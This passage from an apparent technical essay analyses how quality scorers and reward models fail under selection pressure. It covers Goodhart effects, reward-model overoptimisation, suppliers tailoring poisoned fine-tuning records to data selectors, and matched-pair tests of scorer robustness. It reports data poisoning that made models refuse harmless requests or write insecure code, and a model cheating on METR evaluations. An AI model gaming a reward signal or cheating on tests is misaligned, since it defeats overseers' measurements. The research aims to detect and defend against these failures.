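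Keeping the top fraction of a pool creates the same kind of selection pressure as picking the best of a group. The table gives averages for the documents kept from a large pool, first with the normally distributed error above and then with a heavy-tailed error.

| Share of the pool kept | Average score, normal error | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
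| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.06 |

When a scorer's errors are normally distributed, a stricter filter still selects better documents, but the gap between their scores and their value widens. A developer who takes the scores at face value will therefore expect better documents than they get.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Here, that means halving every score. This corrects the overestimate of value but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer selects the same documents. Discounting changes the selection only if some scores are noisier than others, as the scores of very short texts might be.

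#### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens if the error has such a tail and value doesn't. Let V be value and X an independent error. If V has a finite mean and the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, then

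E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In other words, as the cut-off rises without limit, the surviving documents become no better on average than a random sample. (The theorem requires a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, which the common heavy-tailed distributions meet.)

In the last column of the table, value is still normally distributed, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². An error above 10 therefore occurs about once in 100 documents, while a value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million, so a score of 10 is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extreme value. The average value of the kept documents peaks at a little over 0.8, when the developer keeps roughly the top fifth or quarter, and falls towards zero as the developer keeps a smaller share. A developer who watched only the scores would think the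 filter was improving, because the average score rises from about 7 in the top 10% to 20 in the top 1% and 63 in the top 0.1%.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one. When errors in the score are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

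Kwa and colleagues also proved that raising the cut-off increases expected value without limit if the error's tail is thin enough and value has no upper limit. Two scorers could therefore have similar accuracy on ordinary documents but behave in opposite ways under a strict filter.

Whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors of these models are probably light-tailed. The theorems about cut-offs also require error and value to be independent, and they acknowledge that in practice the two don't seem to be.

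A data supplier who tailors texts to the scorer can add as many extreme errors as they like, so the errors in a buyer's pool can have a heavy tail even if the errors on the open web don't.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. They are discussing reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. But a filter that keeps the top 1% of documents uses only their order, so squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 would not change which documents it keeps.

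### What happened with reward models

Most measurements of Goodhart's law in language models concern reward models rather than data filters. A reward model scores the quality of answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a chatbot to get high scores from it.

Measuring how much a chatbot really improves would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a high proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself.

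The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted both curves with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original chatbot's answers and the optimised ones, a measure of how far optimisation has moved them. Then

- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = d(α − βd), and
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β log d).

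The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and checked it at 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall.

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because under the formula for normal errors, value always rises with score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the chatbot's answers move away from those the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

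The same scale applies to data filters. Keeping the top fraction k of a pool gives a divergence of ln(1/k), or 2.3 for the top tenth and 4.6 for the top hundredth. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which removes about 92% of its input, has a divergence of about 2.5. Gao and colleagues went as far as 10, so by this measure ordinary data filters apply fairly mild selection. But α and β depend on the scorer and the data, so we can't use this comparison to locate a filter's own peak.

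#### What later work has added

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the basic pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. More recent experiments have refined it in two ways that matter for data scoring.

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons did better, but couldn't find a clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the divergence that the optimiser may use, and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

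σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits how far the optimiser can move. The other term reflects what can be learned from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 ln N). Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimisation does not raise this upper limit.

The experiments on how peak gold reward depends on M, the number of training comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with M between 600 and 300,000. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. That result barely distinguishes the first two, although √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. Either way, extra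 labels have steeply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about a quarter.

Buying more labels may therefore protect a quality scorer against hard selection less than expected. This conclusion extrapolates from answers to documents, and the theory assumes random gaps in knowledge rather than a consistent preference for one style. More labels from an LLM rater that favors textbook prose would presumably make the small classifier reproduce that preference more exactly.

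The other refinement is that a judge that is more accurate on fixed data can provide a worse training signal. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared creative-writing judges that gave a verdict immediately with judges that reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of story pairs. But when each judge was used to train a writing model, the immediate judges produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same gold model.

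When the judges and writers had 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the immediate judge reached a peak Elo rating (computed from head-to-head contests) of 961. The writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by the end, below the 542 reached by a writer trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge. The off-the-shelf judge had been far less accurate on the fixed set.

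The gold model was itself an immediate judge, trained by the same method as the winning judges, so it may have shared some of their biases. The two kinds of judge also differed in both training method and format, and a limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. Even so, the result should worry developers who choose between two quality classifiers by their accuracy on held-out pages, because the more accurate one could become less reliable than the other once suppliers start writing text to score well on it.

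#### An evaluator under pressure

The same difficulty now affects tests of AI models' abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider these figures robust.

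A rule about cheating changes the result by a factor of more than 20. The case does not involve training data, but a buyer of data faces a similar choice. The average score of a supplier's texts could look excellent or poor depending on whether the buyer accepts texts that the supplier revised using the buyer's own scorer.

### How selection concentrates tailored records

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, studied what a filter does when one supplier tailors harmful records to it. In their fine-tuning setting, a developer collects pairs of instructions and responses from outside suppliers, rates them with a quality scorer (a "selector" in the paper), and trains on a fixed top share, usually the highest-scoring 15%.

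They measured the enrichment factor E of the harmful records. Let r be the harmful share of a pool of N records, S_p the fraction of harmful records that survive selection, and S_c the fraction of clean records that survive. The selected set then contains rN·S_p harmful records and (1 − r)N·S_c clean ones, so its harmful share is

r S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c).

Dividing by r, the share before selection, gives

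E = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c).

Suppose 1% of a pool of 100,000 records is harmful, and the developer keeps 60% of the harmful records but only 10% of the clean ones. That leaves 600 of the 1,000 harmful records and 9,900 of the 99,000 clean ones, or 10,500 in total. The harmful share rises from 1% to 5.7%, so E is about 5.7.

The denominator is the fraction b of the whole pool that the developer keeps, so E = S_p/b. The largest possible enrichment is therefore 1/b, which rises as the filter gets stricter, from 6.7 when it keeps 15% of the pool to 20 when it keeps 5%. The formula holds exactly for any selector, but using it requires measuring the survival rates.

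The identity holds even if no individual record is harmful. If the 1,000 records were competent texts on mortgage refinancing, the developer's corpus would be nearly 6% mortgages instead of 1%. By the same measure, the FineWeb-Edu filter had an enrichment of 3.9 for Science & Technology and 0.5 for Finance & Business in Wettig and colleagues' data.

#### Which selectors concentrated which records

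Ren and colleagues used three kinds of harmful record, which taught a model to refuse harmless requests, to repeat false facts, or to write insecure code. Among the selectors, LESS estimates a record's influence on training, IFD scores its difficulty, and DEITA and AlpaGasus score its quality. The table gives the enrichment of tailored records when each selector kept the top 15%. A dash means Ren and colleagues don't report a measurement for that combination.

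| Selector | Refusing harmless requests | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 6.07 | 3.63 | 0 |
| LESS | 5.45 | 0.09 | – |
| DEITA | 0.93 | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| AlpaGasus | – | 0.17 | – |

Resistance to one kind of bad record did not carry over to another. DEITA slightly diluted the refusal records but selected all 93 insecure-code records, the highest enrichment possible at that budget. IFD concentrated the refusal records but rejected every insecure-code record. LESS had an enrichment of 5.45 for refusals and 0.09 for false facts. A developer who tests a selector with only one kind of bad record therefore learns very little about how it handles other kinds.

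Tailoring accounted for most of the effect that Ren and colleagues measured. With IFD as the selector, untailored refusal records had an enrichment of 1.21, compared with 6.07 for tailored ones. Since E = S_p/b, survival rose from about 18% to 91%.

IFD selected false facts at a higher rate when the scoring model was larger. When it kept the top 5% of a pool containing false facts, their enrichment rose from 2.84 to 5.12 to 7.04 across three scoring models ranging from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues don't establish why.

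Enrichment also rose as the harmful share of the pool fell. With the largest scoring model, it was 7.04 when 10% of the pool was harmful, 10.78 at 1%, and 12.81 at 0.5%. The selection budget was the same each time, so a larger fraction of the tailored harmful records must have been selected, presumably because fewer of them were competing for the same places. Their share of the selected data still fell, from about 70% to 11% and then 6%. A small supplier therefore can't fill most of the corpus this way, but gets a much larger share of the selected data than of the pool.

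The identity depends on how many harmful records pass the cut-off, not on their average score. For six combinations of selector and record type, Ren and colleagues computed the share of harmful records that scored above the cut-off for the top 15% of clean records alone. That share was at least 59.6% in the three combinations with high enrichment and at most 0.8% in the other three. Six combinations is a small sample, and the calculation requires a set of records already known to be harmful, but it takes one round of scoring and no training.

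#### What the surviving records did to the models

The trained models behaved differently where enrichment was high. With IFD and the refusal records, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 94%. Models trained on DEITA's selection of code wrote insecure code in 153 of 270 test cases over three runs, compared with none for models trained on clean data. Scores on general tests of knowledge and programming barely changed in either case, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have missed the problem.

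The evidence on false facts is weaker. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, a 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.2 points of accuracy after training on the data IFD selected, and 3.4 points after training on the whole pool, where the false facts were less concentrated. The 3.4-point loss was not statistically significant.

In a control experiment, Ren and colleagues trained one model on 200 false-fact records chosen by IFD and another on 200 picked at random from the same supply, adding the same 625 clean records to each set. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 30.7% in both cases. This suggests that IFD did harm by letting more false-fact records through, not by picking out especially damaging ones. Each model was trained only once, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

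All of this concerns fine-tuning data and suppliers who can score their own drafts with the selector or an accurate copy of it. Web-scale pretraining data go through different scorers, and their survival rates could be quite different. Ren and colleagues also propose a defence that combines two selectors.

### High-scoring data can be harmful without looking it

Quality filters catch some bad data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, ran several quality-based selectors on datasets that contained openly harmful examples. Stricter filters generally removed more of these examples, which often had low scores.

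But the filters also removed clean data. In one dataset, a selector called Superfiltering discarded clean examples at a higher rate than harmful ones, so the harmful share of the remaining data rose (an enrichment factor above 1), even though the harmful examples had not been tailored to the selector.

Li and colleagues then looked at examples that seem harmless but weaken a model's safety training. The scorer DataMan gave many of them about the same grades as ordinary data, so no cut-off could remove them without also removing much of the good data. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama chat model on 100 such examples that had passed a strict filter, the model gave more harmful answers.

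They also tested examples tailored to the scorer. When the filter discarded 90% of the data, it kept over 90% of the tailored examples that had started from harmful text. By the identity, their enrichment was at least 9 out of a possible 10. Another language model graded the models trained on the surviving examples for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average scores were between 3.30 and 4.01.

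Li and colleagues suggest that these examples push a model's parameters in a direction similar to that of openly harmful examples. They found some similarity between the gradients of the two kinds of examples, particularly in the lower and middle layers, but present this only as a possible explanation.

DataMan may have graded the writing correctly, since a text can be clear, informative and well organised and still make a model less safe. The problem arises when a developer treats the grade as a measure of the text's value as training data, which also depends on effects the scorer wasn't designed to assess.

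### If proxies fail, why do filters work?

Wettig and colleagues' comparison showed that classifier-based filtering improves benchmark results, and developers wouldn't keep using such filters if they didn't help. One could reasonably conclude that Goodhart's law is a minor concern here.

The mathematics partly supports them. With independent normal errors, stricter selection always raises expected value, and even with the heavy-tailed error in the table, the top tenth is clearly better than average. Ordinary web pages vary widely in quality, so a scorer with large errors can still remove spam. Most filters also apply much less optimisation than Gao and colleagues applied to reward models.

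But those benchmark gains come from crawled pages, and few of the people who wrote them were trying to score well on the classifier. The gains are therefore poor evidence about pages from suppliers who are trying to. The benchmarks are also proxies, as Godey and colleagues' experiment with hidden test questions suggests.

A filter can also keep improving the data while a supplier games it. In the earlier example with normal errors, a developer who keeps the top 10% of a pool gets documents with an average value of 1.24. If 1% of the pool consists of tailored texts that are only average in value (0 on this scale) but all pass the filter, the average value of the selected documents drops to about 1.15. The developer still gets over 90% of the benefit of filtering and would probably see a sizeable benchmark gain, even though a tenth of the selected documents were chosen only because their author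 knew the scorer. If the tailored texts make up 5% of the pool, they take half the places and the average value falls to 0.72. At 10%, they fill the whole selection, and filtering is no better than picking documents at random.

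## Test sets with known answers

A tester can check how a scorer handles texts written to get a high score by building texts or corpora whose correct ranking is known in advance. Any difference between the scorer's ranking and the correct one is an error, which the tester can find without training a model.

### Matched pairs for document scores

A scorer can be tested on an explanation of mortgage refinancing and two altered versions of it. The first version changes only the form, perhaps by turning the explanation into a letter, and should score about the same as the original. The second damages the content without changing the form, perhaps by swapping the interest rates of the old and new loans so that the advice no longer makes sense, and should score lower.

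A tester needs both kinds of pair, because a scorer that gives every text a 3 would pass a test made only of form changes.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. It makes the same change to a good answer and a bad one, then checks whether the good answer still scores higher. It compares the two because few changes are perfectly neutral. Wrapping an answer in quotation marks, for example, doesn't alter its meaning, but a grader could fairly call it worse style.

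This works for data scorers too, but it can miss a fault that matters to a developer who filters by a fixed score threshold. If adding a heading raises the scores of both the sound text and the damaged one by a full point, their order stays the same, but both may now pass the filter. The developer should also compare each altered text's score with the original's.

### Did the content really stay the same?

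If a rewrite adds a fact, a higher score than the original's may be correct. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite thousands of essays by American students at six levels of writing quality and told it to preserve the arguments. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with its original and rejected between 0.19% and 3.96% of them, depending on the level.

Those low rates are hard to trust, because the same model did the writing and the checking. In one example, a student mentions the view that teachers should design summer projects so that students can learn over the summer. In the most polished rewrite, such projects "provide a structured opportunity for summer learning". The original doesn't mention structure, and a grader might reward this small addition.

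Wu and colleagues automatically checked some of their changes by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the original and the altered text. This should catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but it would probably miss a single wrong word that reverses a fact.

Human checking is stricter. For the chat questions in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) planted factual errors in correct answers. People then verified that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error. Of 519 questions, 183 passed according to the paper's text, or 129 according to its table of statistics. Planting an error can go wrong in more ways than restyling an essay, so the rejection rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a tester whose checker rejects almost nothing should find out whether the checker works.

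One way to test the checker is to plant content changes in rewrites that people have already confirmed as faithful, and count how many it catches. Suppose it catches 80%, and 5% of all rewrites contain a content change. About 1% of the rewrites that pass would still contain one. These missed changes would matter little if changes in form flipped 6% of the scorer's decisions, but they would matter a lot if changes in form flipped only 1%.

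The checker should look for additions as well as omissions. It can split the original into claims and look for each one in the rewrite, then do the same in reverse. A model other than the one that wrote the rewrite should run this check, and people should read a random sample of the results.

The test also needs a control for the effect of rewriting itself. Kunievsky and Pertusi made an extra set of rewrites with no instructions about style. If these score as high as the stylised rewrites, the high scores probably come from the polish the model adds to any text, not from the chosen style. The Wikipedia-style study had no such control.

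#### Splitting a score gap into content and form

Kunievsky and Pertusi used their rewrites to explain why essays by better-off students scored 0.67 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 6, than essays by poorer students. They assumed that a score is the sum of a content part and a style part. Every essay had been rewritten in the same six styles, so averaging the scores of its rewrites removed style differences between essays. Any remaining gap between the two groups' averages had to come from content.

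By this method, content accounts for 69% of the gap (about 0.46 points) and style for 26% (about 0.17 points). The remaining 5% comes from differences in how graders scored the two groups. When one supplier's texts score higher than another's, a buyer could apply the same method by rewriting a sample from each in the same set of styles and measuring how much of the gap remains.

The result depends on the assumption that a given style adds about the same amount to every essay's score. Also, a statistical model, rather than human graders, predicted the rewrites' scores. It was trained on human grades of the original essays and explained about three-quarters of the variation in those grades.

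### Style against substance in reward models

RM-Bench includes an example of a scorer that fails both halves of a matched-pair test. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding an empty clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong version's score to 4.66.

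Each question in the full benchmark has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. In three of them, both answers have the same style. In three "easy" ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in three "hard" ones, the wrong answer does. A scorer that ignored style would do equally well on all three groups.

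Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best, averaged 70.1% over all comparisons. On the hard comparisons, leading models reached only 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. These results show what the test design can reveal, but they are from October 2024 and don't measure how well current reward models do.

Right and wrong answers in the same style can still differ in length. Among the detailed chat answers, the wrong ones averaged 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a scorer that rewards length would lose accuracy even when comparing answers within that style. The short answers are summaries, which cut the right answers from 351 tokens to 40 on average. A summary of a correct answer should still be correct, so comparisons between right and wrong answers remain valid. But the short and long versions of an answer don't contain the same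 information, so they shouldn't be expected to get the same score.

reWordBench starts from an older benchmark, RewardBench, and applies 28 kinds of change that should leave the better answer ahead. Some are mild, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are severe, such as encoding the question by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. The table gives results for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way.

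| Type of question | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after all changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

The overall drops mix changes that a supplier might make with ones that would never appear in training data, so the paraphrase column is more relevant to a data buyer. For safety questions, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than the other changes did on average. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses reWordBench to compare methods of training reward models, also reports large drops in accuracy after minor edits.

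Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without tailoring them to any particular reward model. They expect that targeted changes would cause larger drops.

### Style effects in LLM graders

Some scorers do hold up. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that grades students' short written answers about how to handle difficult situations at work or in a group. Models from the GPT-5 family identify features of each answer, such as signs of collaboration, and a simple regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5, which spelling and style aren't supposed to affect.

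The researchers altered 545 answers in several ways and scored them again. The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, roughly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Change to the answer | Mean score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
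| Rewritten at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten at a first-year college reading level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Answer moved to another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without raising their scores. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite an older automatic grader whose scores changed by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale when testers duplicated the text.

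Moving answers between questions damages the content without changing the form of any text. A developer could do this with instruction data by shuffling the responses among the instructions. In the results, an answer to the wrong question about the right skill still kept about two-thirds of its score above the minimum of 1. Being roughly on the subject therefore earned substantial credit, a weakness that matters for single-domain data.

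The average score rose by 0.33 points from the simplest reading level to the most complex. Walsh and Ivan consider the reading-level effects very small, which is fair for most purposes, but a supplier can rewrite every text at whichever level scores best. The stock sentence also reduced the standard deviation of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that it raised the scores of weak answers more than those of strong ones, and weak answers are the most likely to be below a threshold.

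These results cover one system, and both researchers work for the company that administers the test. They also report averages rather than flip rates, and the average change can be zero even when many scores rose and many fell.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) found signs of a larger style effect, but with weaker evidence. ChatGPT graded the quality of 99,277 journal articles from their titles and abstracts alone, and the study compared these grades with a readability score based on sentence length and syllables per word. Abstracts that were harder to read had significantly higher grades in 23 of 34 subject areas. Human experts' grades followed the same pattern in nine areas and the opposite in six. Longer words went with higher ChatGPT grades in 28 areas, but with higher expert grades in at most 11.

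This study has no matched pairs, so abstracts that are hard to read may describe more technical or more ambitious research. The comparison with experts is meant to account for this, but for most articles Kousha and Thelwall had only the average expert grade of the department that submitted them, and such an imprecise measure tends to correlate more weakly with anything. They also had individual grades for a sample of 3,000 articles, but these were Thelwall's own estimates. In clinical medicine, the rank correlation between reading difficulty and grade was 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for Thelwall.

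Abstract length had no consistent effect. Longer abstracts got higher ChatGPT grades in history but lower ones in clinical medicine, where journals often impose a fixed structure and word limit. Rewriting a few hundred abstracts at two reading levels, and checking that the content stays the same, would show whether style changes the grade.

### When the test set gives the answer away

A scorer can also pass a badly built test by responding to the format of the answers rather than their correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always followed a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

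Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, looked for similar cues in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that gives one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions, many of them about common misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including word count, number of negations and amount of hedging. Without seeing the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. In another benchmark, HaluEval QA, false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, and the classifier had a 97% chance of ranking a random true answer above a random false one.

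They then built 131 new pairs with the cues inverted. In each pair, the false answer had features that usually mark a true one in TruthfulQA, such as an opening "no", hedging and greater length, while the true answer was a bare assertion. A control set had 131 naturally written pairs. One language model wrote all the answers, another checked which were true, and then a person verified them.

Namjoo and colleagues tested ten classifiers on these pairs, all with the same design as many data filters: a fixed embedding model followed by logistic regression. They trained each classifier on the full TruthfulQA, and again on a cleaned version of 476 pairs that leaves out those with the strongest cues. The table shows five of the ten classifiers.

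| Classifier's input | Inverted pairs, full training set | Inverted pairs, cleaned training set | Natural pairs, full training set | Natural pairs, cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B embeddings | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini embeddings | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| ModernBERT embeddings | 61.8% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B embeddings | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
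| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama-based classifier performs as well as the others on natural pairs, but its 26.7% accuracy on inverted pairs is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that it relied heavily on form. Cleaning the training data significantly improved five of the nine embedding-based classifiers on the inverted pairs and did not significantly change the other four. Training on 476 random pairs did not produce similar gains, so the smaller size of the cleaned set doesn't explain the improvement.

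The surface-only classifier still got every inverted pair wrong after cleaning. The cues were weaker in the cleaned set but apparently not reversed, and the classifier used only those cues. Inverting every cue at once is therefore a harsh test that can detect whether a scorer relies on form, but can't estimate how often it fails on ordinary text.

Before using their own matched pairs, testers should check whether a classifier can tell the originals from the damaged texts using only surface features such as length. If the damaged texts are usually shorter, a scorer that only rewards length will seem to detect sound content.

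### Four corpora for a breadth measure

Corpus scores need matched corpora. The smallest useful design has four, which differ in how many domains and how many forms they contain.

| | One form | Ten forms |
|---|---|---|
| **One domain** | A | B |
| **Ten domains** | C | D |

A good measure of subject breadth should give A and B about the same score, C and D about the same score, and both C and D higher scores than A and B. The comparison between B and C is the most revealing, because B varies only in form and C varies only in subject.

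The following ratio summarises how strongly a measure responds to form compared with domain, using each letter for that corpus's score:

R = [(B − A) + (D − C)] / [(C − A) + (D − B)].

The numerator is the effect of adding forms with one domain plus the effect of adding them with ten. The denominator is the corresponding sum for adding domains. An ideal measure has an R of 0. If the denominator is positive, R is below 1 exactly when C scores higher than B.

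In the earlier Vendi example, with 20 domains and 20 forms, a weight of 0.3 on subject gives scores of 1 for A, 13.4 for B and 4.2 for C. Corpus D, with every form equally common in every domain, scores 35.7. R is then 43.9/25.5, or about 1.7, so the measure responds more to form than to subject. With a weight of 0.9, R falls to about 0.2. Taking logarithms of the scores first can't move R from one side of 1 to the other, but it would change 1.7 to 2.0, so a tester should state which scale they used.

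#### Building the four corpora

The information in A and B has to match, or a difference between them could reflect content. One way to ensure this is to write 100 short fact sheets in each of ten domains, and then have a model turn every fact sheet into ten forms, for a total of 10,000 texts. Each corpus contains 100 of them:

- A has all 100 fact sheets from one domain, in one form.
- B has the same 100 fact sheets, with ten in each form.
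- C has ten fact sheets from each domain, all in one form.
- D has ten fact sheets from each domain, with one in each form.

The tester should repeat the comparison with each domain as the single domain and each form as the single form. Otherwise the result might depend on a quirk of one domain, such as mortgages, or one form, such as letters.

A fifth corpus could contain only ten fact sheets from one domain, each in all ten forms. A supplier who did a tenth of the research would deliver a corpus like this, and a measure of content diversity should not score it higher than A.

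The domains must suit the buyer's purpose. If all ten are branches of finance, C won't be broad enough to test a measure meant for general web text. Changing the subject also changes the vocabulary, so C and D will always vary somewhat more in form. A measure that only counts words might score C above A and look better than it is.

### Graded series

Four corpora show whether a measure scores broad data above narrow data, but not whether it can distinguish five domains from ten. A tester can check this with a series of corpora that cover increasing numbers of domains, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, while the number of texts and the mix of forms stay fixed. A second series should add forms to a single domain. The measure should rise across the first series and stay flat across the second.

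This extends a method from Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They varied one aspect of diversity and calculated the rank correlation between its level and a measure's score. In their content test, people answered a prompt five times, making the answers as different as possible in content and structure. Each person then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times. Both sets had varied wording, but only the first had varied content.

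Tevet and Berant compared this with a test in which they raised only the sampling temperature of a language model. The table shows the rank correlations for replies to online comments. Sentence-BERT is an embedding model, and the human score is the average of raters' judgements of the whole set.

| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.80 | 0.59 |
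| Human rating | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct-n did best on the temperature test and worst on the content test, so a developer who validated measures with temperature alone would choose the measure that responds least to content.

In the content test, even a perfect measure gets a rank correlation of only about 0.87. The test has two levels of diversity, with equal numbers of sets at each, and it treats sets at the same level as equal, while the measure ranks them. On another of the three tasks, writing endings for stories, human ratings reached 0.85, close to that maximum, compared with 0.77 for Sentence-BERT and 0.57 for distinct-n.

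Tevet and Berant also released a harder collection of 3,000 sets, chosen so that distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. On the reply-writing part, human ratings reached a correlation of 0.7 and the best automatic measure reached 0.6. Testers could select texts for the four corpora in the same way, so that word variety doesn't rise with the number of domains.

A series with more steps is harder to pass by luck. A measure that ordered corpora at random would put four in the right order one time in 24, but six only one time in 720. Rank correlation ignores how much the score rises at each step, so a measure that hardly rises after three domains could still get a perfect result. Testers should also plot the scores.

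Another useful series keeps all ten domains but steadily increases the share of one. The score should fall as that share grows, but it won't if the measure ignores proportions, as PLDiv does.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a tester changes the form of 1,000 texts and the scorer's accept-or-reject decision flips for 60 of them. The flip rate is 6%, and its 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

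or about 1.5 percentage points, either way. With only 100 pairs, the interval would be nearly 5 points either way, too wide to tell a fairly robust scorer from a poor one.

The formula fails when there are no flips, because it gives an interval of zero width. The tester can instead find the highest true flip rate at which a test would still show no flips 5% of the time. For 300 trials, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the true rate is probably below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. This bound applies only to texts drawn in the same way as the 300, so it doesn't cover text from a supplier who tries hundreds of drafts and submits the one that passes.

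Pairs made from the same original aren't independent. If 100 originals have ten rewrites each, and the correlation between flips of the same original is 0.5, the 1,000 pairs contain about as much information as 182 independent ones. The interval around 6% grows to about 3.4 points either way. Testers can account for this with a bootstrap that resamples originals, keeping all the rewrites of each one together. Namjoo and colleagues do the equivalent with their true and false pairs.

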